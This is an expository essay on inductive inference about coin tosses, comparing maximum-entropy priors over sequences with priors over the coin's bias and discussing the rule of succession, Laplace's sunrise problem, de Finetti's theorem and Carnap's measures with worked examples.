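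The loss of entropy can be small. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability. Two heads then have probability 0.3125, as do two tails, and each mixed sequence has probability 0.1875. One head raises the probability of heads on the second toss from 0.5 to 0.625. The entropy of the two tosses is 1.954 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniform distribution over the four sequences. The difference of 0.046 bits is the average amount of information the first toss gives about the second.

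The logician George Boole noticed the failure to learn in 1854, while examining the standard argument that every sunrise makes the next one more probable. That argument treats all possible probabilities of a sunrise as equally likely. Boole compared a sunrise to drawing a white ball from a bag of black and white balls, and he treated every possible colouring of the balls as equally likely. If the bag holds μ balls and we put each one back after drawing it, one white ball raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(2μ), only because we might draw the same ball again. With ten balls the probability rises to 0.55. With infinitely many balls it stays at 1/2, however many white balls we have drawn. Boole pointed out that both assumptions spread our ignorance equally but give different answers. He did not think probability theory could tell us which to adopt.

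### Fixing the expected number of heads

In his 1968 paper, Jaynes considered someone who knows one thing about the tosses, that the expected number of heads in n tosses is np. Let r be the number of heads in a particular sequence. By the general solution, the sequence has probability e^(λr)/Z. Each toss contributes a factor of e^λ to the exponential if it lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so the sum over all sequences is Z = (1 + e^λ)ⁿ. The expected number of heads is then n e^λ/(1 + e^λ). This equals np when e^λ = p/(1−p), and substituting gives

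P(sequence) = p^r (1−p)^(n−r).

This is the probability of the sequence for independent tosses of a coin whose bias is known to be p. If we expect seven heads in ten tosses, for example, λ is about 0.847 and the probability of ten heads is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028.

Independence was not among the constraints. Jaynes explains that it results because the information concerned individual tosses and not how they relate to one another. Assuming a correlation would lower the entropy and so, in his view, add an arbitrary assumption. However, many other priors have the same expected number of heads. With p = 1/2, one of them is the prior for the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins, under which the tosses always match. Jizba and Korbel's objection to strong system independence applies here too. Choosing independence has large consequences. With p = 0.7, it keeps the probability of heads at 0.7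 even after a hundred tails in a row.

If we have information about how neighbouring tosses are related, we can include it as a constraint. Jaynes showed that when the constraints are the average frequencies of single results and of neighbouring pairs, the maximum-entropy distribution for long sequences is a Markov chain, in which each result depends on the past only through the result just before it. Suppose we know only that neighbouring tosses match three times out of four on average. Maximising entropy then gives a probability of 0.75 that each toss repeats the last. After a hundred heads, the probability of another is 0.75, but if the next toss lands tails, the probability of heads drops to 0.25. Someone reasoning this way responds to the data, but the hundred heads don't make them any more inclined to think that the coin favours heads.

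### The poorly informed robot

Jaynes returned to the uniform prior on sequences in chapter 9 of *Probability Theory*, under the heading "The poorly informed robot". The robot, an imaginary machine that appears throughout the book, reasons by the rules of probability from whatever information its user supplies. Here the user supplies only the number of possible results at each trial. With two results, the robot gives each of the 2ⁿ sequences the same probability, so the results of earlier tosses never change its prediction for the next one.

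Jaynes replies to anyone who finds this absurd that nobody told the robot the tosses repeat the same experiment. Its information fits n tosses of one coin, but it fits n unrelated yes-or-no questions equally well. If the first question is whether a coin landed heads and the second is whether it rained in Lima yesterday, the answer to the first should not affect the probability the robot assigns to rain.

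Jaynes compared five reasoners who have all just seen a coin land heads three times, to show how much depends on the information. The table also gives the probability each would have assigned to three heads before the first toss.

| What the reasoner knows | Three heads in a row | Heads on the fourth toss |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there are two possible results | 0.125 | 1/2 |
| The coin is symmetrical, from an inspection | 0.125 | 1/2 |
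| The coin may be lopsided, in an unknown direction | 0.144 | 0.571 |
| The coin has either two heads or two tails | 0.5 | 1 |
| A mechanism forces exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses | 0.121 | 47/97 ≈ 0.485 |

For the suspicious reasoner, Jaynes needed only a probability above 1/2. The figures in that row are based on a probability of 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.1 for each of the biases 0.25 and 0.75. The next row is based on equal probabilities for two heads and two tails. Before the first toss, all five reasoners give heads a probability of 1/2.

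The ignorant reasoner and the one who inspected the coin assign the same probability to every possible sequence of tosses, so no results can make their forecasts differ. They would respond differently to other news, such as a friend mentioning that the coin came from a joke shop. The inspector could weigh this against their earlier evidence against a trick coin, whereas the ignorant reasoner would have to build a new prior.

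The reasoner who knows that the mechanism produces exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is also maximising entropy. About 10²⁹ sequences meet that condition, and with no further information the reasoner gives each the same probability. If the first three tosses are heads, 47 of the remaining 97 must be heads, so heads is slightly less probable than tails on the next toss. If the first 50 are all heads, the next toss must be tails. If the reasoner had known only that the *expected* number of heads was 50, λ would have been zero and the tosses would have been independent.

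Jaynes's reply explains the robot's behaviour well, but a person who tosses an unknown coin knows that it is the same coin each time. Adding this knowledge as a constraint does not make the robot learn, whether the constraint is that the order of the results makes no difference to the probability of a sequence or that all the tosses share a single bias. The uniform prior on sequences satisfies both, because it is exactly what independent tosses with a bias of 1/2 produce, so it is still the distribution with the most entropy. To learn, the robot also needs probabilities for the different biases the coin might have, and those are a prior on the bias.

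### Is failing to learn a defect?

In *On Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1945) wanted to define how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and he considered giving every complete description of the world the same probability. In his example, each of 101 things either has a certain property or lacks it. Under this definition, the probability that the last one has the property is 1/2, whether all of the first hundred have it or none do. Carnap called the proposal "entirely inadequate" because it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He thought Wittgenstein had put forward the same definition in the *Tractatus* without working out its consequences.

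Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible number of things with the property, which for a coin leads to Laplace's rule of succession. He conceded that equal probabilities for complete descriptions look just as plausible at first glance, and that only its consequences could justify his choice. He required any acceptable prior to allow learning from observations, even for someone who has no information about how they are connected, so on his view the robot's prior is wrong. Jaynes thought the ability to learn had to come from such information, so on his view the robot only needs to know more.

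In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, uses an urn of ten red and white balls to argue that nobody can learn without prior assumptions. We draw balls without putting any back, and the first three are red. If we know that the urn started with five of each colour, the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7. If somebody picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as the probability of red for each ball, it is 4/5. If a monkey filled the urn, choosing red with probability 1/4 each time, it is still 1/4. Before any draws, the probability of red was 1/2 in the first two cases, but drawing three red balls lowers it in the first and raises it in the second.

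Yudkowsky calls the assumptions that make learning possible "inductive bias", meaning that the prior favours some patterns of observations over others. The term is unrelated to a coin's bias θ. Somebody with a maximum-entropy prior has no inductive bias and, in Yudkowsky's words, will "never learn anything, ever". His later encyclopedia entry *Inductive prior* applies this to a coin that lands heads thirty times in a row. The claim holds for the uniform prior on sequences, but not for everything that people call a maximum-entropy prior. In a comment on badger's *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias* (2011), Oscar Cunningham wrote that by "maximum entropy" he would have meant the uniform prior, which certainly changes with evidence, and that the monkey's prior was not maximum entropy. He evidently had the uniform prior on θ in mind. By Jaynes's 1968 result, the monkey's prior does have the greatest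 entropy over sequences if the expected number of red balls is fixed at 2.5.

Under a uniform prior over sequences of tosses, learning from past tosses doesn't improve predictions of the next one. Any rule that predicts the next toss from the earlier ones, such as "bet on whichever side has come up more often", has an even chance of being right, because after any record half of the possible continuations start with heads and half with tails. The opposite rule has the same chance. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2015 from the principle of indifference that the world is more likely to be friendly to induction than hostile to it. Barnett and Li reply in *Fool Me Once* that in White's main test cases, indifference makes induction no more accurate than random guessing.

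A forecaster with the uniform prior learns nothing from the tosses and receives a logarithmic penalty of 1 bit per toss whatever happens, or 2 bits over two tosses. For a forecaster who gives equal probability to biases of 0.25 and 0.75, the penalty over two tosses is 1.678 bits if the results match and 2.415 if they differ. Learning is therefore a gamble, as Yudkowsky also notes, because a prior can raise the probability of some sequences only by lowering the probability of others.

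The gamble can risk very little, though. Suppose a forecaster gives 99 percent of their probability to the uniform prior on sequences and 1 percent to the hypothesis that the coin has two heads. Every sequence keeps at least 99 percent of its uniform probability, so over any number of tosses the forecaster can lose at most 0.0145 bits compared with the uniform prior. If the coin lands heads thirty times in a row, the forecaster's penalty is about 6.6 bits, compared with 30 under the uniform prior. Someone who cares only about the worst case will still refuse the gamble, because its worst case is 0.0145 bits worse. I think this is a stronger objection to worst-case reasoning than to learning.

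The philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Wayne Myrvold disagree about whether such extreme caution is reasonable. Pettigrew defended the principle of indifference by arguing that a person with no evidence should choose the probabilities that are most accurate in the worst case. *Learning is a Risky Business* (Myrvold 2017) objected that these probabilities make it impossible to learn from experience. If learning should be possible, Myrvold argued, we have reason to reject Pettigrew's caution. A less cautious rule, which averages the best and worst cases, allows some learning, but not the kind one would expect.

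Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, accepts part of the objection. He now holds that people may reasonably differ in how much risk of inaccuracy they accept, so the uniform prior is permitted but no longer required. His example is an urn with four balls, of which either one or three are green. We draw a ball, put it back and draw again. The two possible urns and four possible sequences of draws make eight cases, and a sufficiently cautious person gives each case probability 1/8. If the first ball is green, that person's probability that the second is green stays at 1/2, and so does their probability that the urn has three green balls.

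The natural repair is to require that the probability of drawing green be 1/4 given the urn with one green ball in four, and 3/4 given the other urn. If the two urns are equally probable, a green ball then raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 5/8. But someone who ranks the eight cases from best to worst for their own accuracy, and chooses a prior by weighting them, gets this prior only by putting at least 9/16 of the weight on the best two. Pettigrew also considers judging a prior by its expected accuracy for each urn. With that method, even a cautious person ends up with a prior that lets them learn from the draws. He is unsure which method is right and allows both, along with the scepticism about induction that the first can lead to.

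The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examined a way of scoring accuracy that leads to a uniform prior, which gives sceptical hypotheses as much weight as ordinary ones. He concluded that no rational person could hold this prior and suggested that the scoring rule may be at fault.

Pettigrew's urn seems to me a harder case for permissiveness than the robot. Someone who gives all eight cases the same probability gives green a probability of 1/2 even if they suppose that only one ball in four is green, and so ignores something they know about urns. The robot has no such information to ignore, since its list contains only sequences of results. A person with an unknown coin is more like the person with the urn. If they grant that the bias might be 0.9, they should also grant that a long run of heads would be evidence for it, which the uniform prior on sequences rules out.

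## What does it say about the coin's bias?

Anyone who accepts that the coin's bias θ might be 0.9 needs a prior on θ. Since θ can be any number from 0 to 1, that prior is a density, a curve p(θ) whose area over an interval is the probability that θ lies in that interval. To maximise entropy over densities, we first have to define the entropy of a density.

### Entropy of a continuous quantity

The obvious definition replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral, −∫ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) dθ. Jaynes objected that nobody had derived this formula, because Shannon's theorem covers only discrete cases. He started instead from a list of separate points and let them crowd together. Suppose we round the bias to one of N equally spaced values. Each value has probability of about p(θ)/N, so the entropy of the rounded bias is about

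log₂ N − ∫ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) dθ.

The first term grows without limit as the rounding gets finer, but it is the same for every density, so we can drop it when comparing them. If the points crowd together unevenly, with density m(θ), what remains is

H = −∫ p(θ) log₂ [p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ.

Here m is the base measure. If we describe the coin by another quantity, such as θ², then p and m change by the same factor and H stays the same, as *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) notes.

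With an even base measure, m(θ) = 1 everywhere, so the entropy is −∫ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) dθ. This can be negative. If we know that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the uniform density on that interval is 5, and its entropy is −log₂ 5 = −2.32 bits. We can see why by rounding the bias to one of 1,000 equally spaced values. About 200 of them are still possible, and log₂ 200 is 2.32 less than log₂ 1,000.

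By the continuous version of Gibbs's inequality, H is never above zero when m is a probability density, and it reaches zero only if p = m. With no constraint and a uniform base measure, the maximum-entropy prior on the bias is therefore uniform, p(θ) = 1. But the same argument works for any base measure, so the principle returns the m we put in unless we add a constraint. A base measure uniform in θ², for example, would lead to a different prior. Jaynes noted that, apart from a constant factor, m is the prior for complete ignorance, and that finding it is the problem that "has always plagued Bayesian statistics".

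### The rule of succession

Given θ, a particular sequence with r heads in n tosses has probability θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales the result to have area 1, so a uniform prior gives a posterior proportional to θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r).

Densities of this shape form the Beta family. Beta(a, b), for positive a and b, is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) and has mean a/(a+b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so r heads in n tosses turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(r+1, n−r+1). The other members of the family are maximum-entropy priors too. If we knew the averages of ln θ and ln(1−θ), the general solution with an even base measure would be the exponential of a weighted sum of those two functions, which is a Beta density. But it is hard to imagine anyone knowing those averages, so in practice people use the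 family because it is easy to update.

The predictive probability of heads is the average of θ over the posterior. For whole numbers a and b,

∫₀¹ θ^a (1−θ)^b dθ = a! b! / (a+b+1)!

so the average is

[(r+1)! (n−r)! / (n+2)!] ÷ [r! (n−r)! / (n+1)!] = (r+1)/(n+2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* (2025) describes as the mean of an updated Beta distribution. After an unbroken run of n heads, the posterior is (n+1)θⁿ, and *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) that the next toss is heads.

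The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head, 4/5 after three heads, and 8/12, or about 0.667, after seven heads in ten tosses, a little below the observed frequency of 0.7. After n tosses, the prediction is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight n/(n+2), and 1/2, with weight 2/(n+2). The observed frequency has 10/12 of the weight after ten tosses and 99.8 percent after 1,000.

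Under the uniform prior, the order of the results does not affect the probability of a sequence. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, multiplies out the predictions for heads, tails, heads, heads and gets 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. If the tail comes last, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, also 1/20. Tosses with this property are called exchangeable, and a reasoner with the uniform prior needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. Jaynes wanted something like this for his robot. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, a chapter of *Probability Theory* (2003), he looked for a way to let it store general conclusions so that it need not search its whole memory for every new problem.

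### Bayes and the equal counts

Thomas Bayes reached the uniform prior by another route. He imagined throwing a ball onto a level square table, where it was equally likely to stop anywhere, and drawing a line through the place where it stopped. He then imagined throwing a second ball n times and counting how often it stopped on a chosen side of the line. The share of the table on that side corresponds to θ, and its prior is uniform because the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere.

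On Bayes's table, all values of θ are equally likely, but he needed a reason to assume the same for an event about which we know nothing. Before anyone throws a ball, the probability of r successes in n throws is the number of orders in which they can occur, n!/(r!(n−r)!), times the average of θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r), which is r!(n−r)!/(n+1)!. The product is 1/(n+1) for every r from 0 to n. Bayes argued that we have no reason to expect one number of successes more than another for an unknown event, so the same rule should apply.

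For ten tosses, each count of heads from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11, or about 0.091. Under the uniform prior on sequences, the probability is 0.246 for five heads and 0.001 for ten. For two tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/3, which matches the earlier result from treating the three possible numbers of heads as equally likely.

The argument requires all possible counts of heads to be equally probable for every number of tosses n. Suppose a coin's bias θ is either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. For one, two or three tosses, all the counts are equally probable, just as they are under the uniform prior. For four tosses, two heads have probability 0.167 and three heads 0.222. If the counts are equally probable for every n, the average of θⁿ must always be 1/(n+1), and only the uniform prior has all of these averages.

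After Bayes died, his friend Richard Price had the essay published in the Royal Society's volume for 1763. Zabell collects evidence that Bayes had the main results by 1749, including a notebook entry and a book published that year by David Hartley, who credits an "ingenious Friend" with a solution. Zabell suggests Bayes may have been answering David Hume, who set out his problem of induction in 1748. According to Price, Bayes came to worry that his assumption "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable", and so moved his reasons for it into a separate note.

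The same rule follows without any mention of a bias. Suppose an urn holds N balls, each black or white, and all the possible numbers of black balls are equally probable. We draw balls without replacement. If the first n are all black, the probability that the next is black is (n+1)/(n+2), whatever the size of the urn. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived this in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad rediscovered it in 1918. Zabell explains that the two rules agree because the probabilities of the counts determine the probability of every sequence when results are exchangeable, and the counts are equally probable in both cases.

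This lets us derive the rule of succession from maximum entropy without a base measure. If we will toss a coin exactly 100 times, we can maximise the entropy of the number of heads, which gives each count from 0 to 100 probability 1/101, and then treat all sequences with the same count as equally probable. The predictions are exactly Laplace's. Instead of choosing a base measure, we have chosen to maximise the entropy of the count rather than that of the sequence.

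### When the expected bias is known

Suppose a workshop has tossed each of its coins many times, and its records show an average bias of 0.3. For a new coin from the same workshop, the constraint is that the average of θ is 0.3. With an even base measure, the general solution is

p(θ) = k e^(−kθ) / (1 − e^(−k)),

an exponential density cut off at 0 and 1. Its mean is 1/k − 1/(e^k − 1). Setting this to 0.3 and solving numerically gives k ≈ 2.67. Udwadia (1989), in *Some Results on Maximum Entropy Distributions*, derived the solution for engineers who know only the limits and the mean of some quantity, such as the stiffness of a building. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) uses the same density under the name "Conrad distribution". If the mean is 1/2, k is zero and the density is uniform, so learning that the expected bias is 1/2 changes nothing.

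The table compares this density with two others that have the same mean. The columns for ranges of θ give the probability that the bias falls in each range.

| Prior with mean 0.3 | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Entropy (bits) | Heads after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated exponential | 0.445 | 0.261 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.052 | −0.36 | 0.50 |
| Even from 0 to 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | −0.74 | 0.40 |
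| Beta(3, 7) | 0.262 | 0.506 | 0.207 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

The maximum-entropy prior keeps every bias possible, but its density is highest at θ = 0, so a coin that almost never lands heads is more probable than one with a bias near 0.3. That is an odd belief about coins from one workshop, which one would expect to have similar biases. This expectation is information about the spread of the biases, which the mean alone doesn't include.

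A reasoner who adopts the truncated exponential learns quickly because it is so spread out. The next table compares its predictions with those from the uniform prior.

| Results so far | Heads next, uniform prior | Heads next, truncated exponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 tail | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| 1 head | 0.667 | 0.501 |
| 3 heads | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.667 | 0.618 |
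| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.700 | 0.699 |

A single head raises the probability of another head from 0.3 to 0.5. When we maximised the entropy of the sequence, with three heads expected in every ten tosses, the probability of heads stayed at 0.3 whatever the earlier tosses showed.

A known spread is also a constraint. Udwadia considered a quantity whose mean is at the middle of its range and whose standard deviation is known. For a bias with mean 1/2, the uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.289. If the known value is smaller, the maximum-entropy density is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. If it is larger, the density is highest at 0 and 1. The largest possible value is 0.5, which puts all the probability on 0 and 1, as in the drawer that holds one two-headed and one two-tailed coin.

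### The sunrise problem

In 1774 Laplace published a memoir on reasoning from events to their causes. According to Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, it was the first widely read treatment of the subject. The calculation that made the rule of succession notorious appeared in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), first published in French in 1814. Laplace took history to have begun 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, ago. Since the sun had risen on every one of those days, the rule gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day.

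Hume had already used the sunrise example in 1739, when he wrote that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Price replied in his appendix to Bayes's essay by imagining a person newly arrived in the world who sees the sun come back a million times. He gave odds of 2 to the millionth power to one that the sun was more likely than not to return each time, which is not the probability of the next sunrise. Similarly, after ten heads in a row, the uniform prior gives a probability of 2047/2048 that the coin's bias is above 1/2, but only 11/12 that the next toss lands heads.

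People have ridiculed Laplace's odds ever since, usually without quoting his next sentence. In it he adds that the number is incomparably greater for someone who understands what produces the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now stop it. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes this caveat and notes that a long debate followed anyway. Price had likewise said that his figures assumed total ignorance of nature. Zabell reads the calculation as showing only what follows from repetition alone, which seems right to me. It is a mistake to treat the number as the probability of a sunrise for anyone who has heard of the earth's rotation.

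The rule requires every trial to have the same unknown bias. Laplace observed that if we change the coin at each throw, we can learn nothing about future throws from past ones. More generally, the trials must be exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson stated this condition in 1924. Sunrises don't meet it. If the sun ever failed to rise, something would have happened to the earth or the sun, and it would probably fail to rise the next day too. A single failure would therefore be more probable on the last day of a record than in the middle.

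Exchangeability alone isn't enough, because the counts must be equally probable too. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician, gave a formula in 1937 that covers every exchangeable case. After r heads and s tails, with n = r + s, it amounts to

odds of heads next = (r+1)/(s+1) × P(r+1 heads in n+1 tosses) / P(r heads in n+1 tosses),

where both probabilities are the ones assigned before the first toss. If the counts are equally probable, the last fraction is 1, and seven heads in ten tosses give odds of 8 to 4, which is Laplace's answer. Under the uniform prior on sequences, eight heads in eleven tosses are half as probable as seven, so the odds are even. The formula also covers the mechanism that forces exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses. The mathematician John Venn had objected to Laplace's rule with cases like this, in which past successes make the next one less likely.

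An ordinary coin is the most common case in which the counts of heads should not be equally probable. The uniform prior gives a 10 percent probability to a bias above 0.9 and only 2 percent to one between 0.49 and 0.51, which does not match what people believe about ordinary coins. After three heads, the uniform prior gives a fourth head a probability of 0.8, so someone who trusts it would bet $3 to win $1 on that outcome. If the coin is fair, they lose $1 on average. Someone who starts from Beta(50, 50), which is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and seeing 49 heads and 49 tails, gives the fourth head a probability of 53/103, or 0.515, and would decline the bet.

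The rule gives probabilities that are too low where a pattern might hold without exception. Jaynes describes finding a jar of an unlabelled compound and seeing one sample of it dissolve in water. Most people conclude that all of it is soluble, but the rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve, and 2/101 that the next 99 all will. In general, after n successes in a row, the probability that the first N trials will all be successes is (n+1)/(N+1). Zabell applies this formula to Laplace's sunrise example and finds a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

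This result comes from the uniform prior, which gives probability zero to θ being exactly 1. No number of heads can raise a probability from zero. The remedy is to give the exact value some probability at the start, as Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1919. If someone gives 1 percent probability to a two-headed coin and spreads the other 99 percent evenly over the biases from 0 to 1, the probability that the coin has two heads is 10 percent after ten heads in a row and 91 percent after 1,000.

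## Why do the two answers disagree?

The uniform prior on sequences and the uniform prior on the bias both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. For two heads in a row, the uniform prior on sequences gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The uniform prior on the bias gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because a first head makes a second more likely. The table extends the comparison and gives entropies in bits.

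| | Uniform prior on sequences | Uniform prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads after one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ten heads in ten tosses | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Ten tosses that alternate, starting with heads | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 |
| Entropy of one toss | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of two tosses | 2 | 1.918 |
| Entropy of ten tosses | 10 | 8.45 |
| Entropy of the number of heads in ten tosses | 2.71 | 3.46 |

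For two tosses, the uniform prior on the bias θ gives each matching pair a probability of 1/3 and each mixed pair 1/6. The entropy is 2 × 1/3 × 1.585 + 2 × 1/6 × 2.585 = 1.918 bits, compared with 2 bits under the uniform prior on sequences. The uniform prior on the bias therefore does not maximize uncertainty about what we will observe, and the gap widens with more tosses. As the number of tosses grows, its entropy per toss approaches 0.721 bits, the average entropy of a single toss over all values of θ. A thousand tosses have about 726 bits of entropy under this prior and 1,000 under the uniform prior on sequences.

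The missing bits are the information a reasoner expects the early tosses to give about the later ones. Whether that expectation improves the reasoner's predictions depends on the coin. Ten heads in a row have a surprise of 3.5 bits under the uniform prior on the bias, compared with 10 bits under the uniform prior on sequences. Ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails have a surprise of 11.4 bits under the first prior and 10 under the second.

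### Counts and orders

Shannon's condition on choices made in stages shows where the difference comes from. We can learn a sequence of ten tosses by first learning how many heads it contains and then the order of the tosses. The entropy of the sequence is the entropy of the count plus the average entropy of the order once we know the count. For the uniform prior on sequences, the total is 2.71 + 7.29 = 10 bits. For the uniform prior on the bias, it is 3.46 + 4.99 = 8.45 bits.

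In ten tosses, five heads can occur in 252 orders and ten heads in only one. Maximising the entropy of the sequence therefore favours counts near the middle, which leave the most uncertainty about the order. The uniform prior on the bias makes the count as uncertain as possible but leaves less uncertainty about the order. The two priors differ even more in the entropy of the bias θ itself. If we round θ to one of 1,000 values, the uniform prior on the bias has 9.97 bits of entropy, while the uniform prior on sequences has none because it is equivalent to certainty that θ is 0.5.

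A compromise that maximises the entropy of the bias θ and the tosses together makes the prior depend on how many tosses we plan, which tells us nothing about the coin. With a uniform base measure, the joint entropy for n tosses is the entropy of the prior on θ plus n times the average entropy of a toss. The density that maximises it is proportional to exp{n h(θ)}, where h(θ) is the entropy of one toss in nats. This density is uniform when no tosses are planned. With ten planned, one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.545, and with 1,000 planned, to 0.5005.

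### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The textbook chapter *Exchangeable beliefs* compares 1,000 rocks from a crater on Mars, some of which contain the iron mineral haematite, with 1,000 consecutive days on which a share price did or did not fall. To infer item 735 from 100 others, we would want the days closest to day 735 for the share price, but any 100 rocks chosen unsystematically would do. Shuffling the catalogue of rocks would lose nothing we cared about. Similarly, we regard the tosses of a coin as exchangeable if we would not mind losing their order, but we would mind if we suspected that the tosser was getting better at producing heads.

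De Finetti proved what this judgment commits us to. Suppose the tosses could go on for ever, and that for any number of them the order makes no difference to the probability of a sequence. Then there is exactly one prior on θ such that every sequence with r heads in n tosses has the probability

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r) p(θ) dθ.

Here p(θ) may put positive probability on single values of θ. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The theorem starts from beliefs about the tosses alone and derives the bias from them.

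An urn shows why de Finetti's theorem holds. Suppose we will toss the coin N times and are told that R of the results are heads. Because all orders are equally probable, the first few tosses are like draws without replacement from an urn with R balls marked heads and N − R marked tails. If N is 100 and R is 70, the probability that the first three are heads is (70 × 69 × 68)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.3385. If N is 10,000 and R is 7,000, it is 0.34296, and as N grows it approaches 0.7³ = 0.343, the value for independent tosses with bias θ = 0.7. We do not know R, so we average over its possible values. In the limit, our probabilities for the fraction R/N become the prior on θ.

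This argument derives the infinite case from finite ones, which fits Jaynes's view that infinite sets are acceptable only as limits of finite ones. In the preface to *Probability Theory*, he wrote that he had long thought himself close to de Finetti but found that "little more than a loose philosophical agreement remains". His main complaint was that de Finetti's way of treating infinite sets produced needless paradoxes.

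Both of our priors for the coin are exchangeable, so the theorem gives each a prior on θ. The uniform prior on sequences corresponds to a prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0.5. It therefore assumes with certainty that the coin is fair, although it seemed to express complete ignorance about the tosses.

Uncertainty about the bias trades off against uncertainty about the tosses. Suppose the prior on θ has mean 1/2 and variance v. The probability of two heads is the average of θ², which is 1/4 + v, so after one head the probability of another is 1/2 + 2v. This is 2/3 under the uniform prior on the bias, where v is 1/12, and 1 for the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins, where v is 1/4. The entropy of two tosses is 1 bit plus the entropy of an event with probability 1/2 + 2v, which is highest when v = 0. Maximising the entropy of the tosses therefore removes all uncertainty about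 the bias, so the tosses can't teach us anything about it.

Requiring exchangeability did not make the robot learn because, by de Finetti's theorem, exchangeability implies that the robot has some prior on θ but does not determine which one.

*De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) connects de Finetti's theorem to maximum entropy by conditioning exchangeable sequences on the observed average of some function of the results. The predictions then take the exponential form that Jaynes's principle gives. For a coin, the only such average is the frequency of heads. If we learn that 70 percent of the tosses in a very long record were heads, a few tosses from that record look independent, each with a 0.7 probability of heads, whatever exchangeable prior we began with. Jaynes obtained the same probabilities in 1968 from the *expected* number of heads. Maximising entropy over sequences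 thus treats an expectation of 0.7 as if it were a long-run frequency of 0.7, which explains why a hundred tails cannot change the predicted probability of heads.

The theorem can fail for sequences that have to end. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked heads and one marked tails, and we draw both. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but the results never match. No prior on θ can produce this, because it would make the probability of a match 1/2 + 2v, which is never below 1/2. *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Kerns and Székely, 2006) shows that finite exchangeable sequences are always mixtures of independent ones if the weights may be negative. For this urn, the weights are 2 on θ = 0.5 and −1/2 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1. Two heads then get 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, and heads followed by tails gets 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Negative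 weights are not probabilities, so this urn has no prior on the bias in the ordinary sense. This problem doesn't arise for a coin that we can toss as long as we like.

### Carnap's two measures

Carnap faced the same choice in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes his scheme for four things that each either have a property or lack it. There are 16 possible combinations, which Carnap called state-descriptions. If we ignore which things have the property and count only how many do, five cases remain, which he called structure-descriptions. With four tosses of a coin, the state-descriptions are the sequences of heads and tails, and the structure-descriptions are the possible numbers of heads.

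| Heads in four tosses | Number of sequences | Each sequence, if sequences are equally probable | Each sequence, if counts are equally probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

After three heads, the fourth toss gives either HHHH or HHHT. If all sequences are equally probable, heads and tails have equal chances. If all counts of heads are equally probable, HHHH has probability 1/5, and HHHT has probability 1/20 because four sequences with three heads share the same 1/5. Heads then has probability (1/5)/(1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5, as in the rule of succession.

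Carnap made his choice by elimination. He first required every state-description to have a positive probability, so that nobody rules out a possibility in advance. He then required inductive logic to treat all individuals alike, a condition now called exchangeability. He remarked that earlier writers on probability all seemed to have assumed this principle but had rarely, if ever, stated it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read Johnson's statement of it and taken notes, but had forgotten it by the late 1940s.

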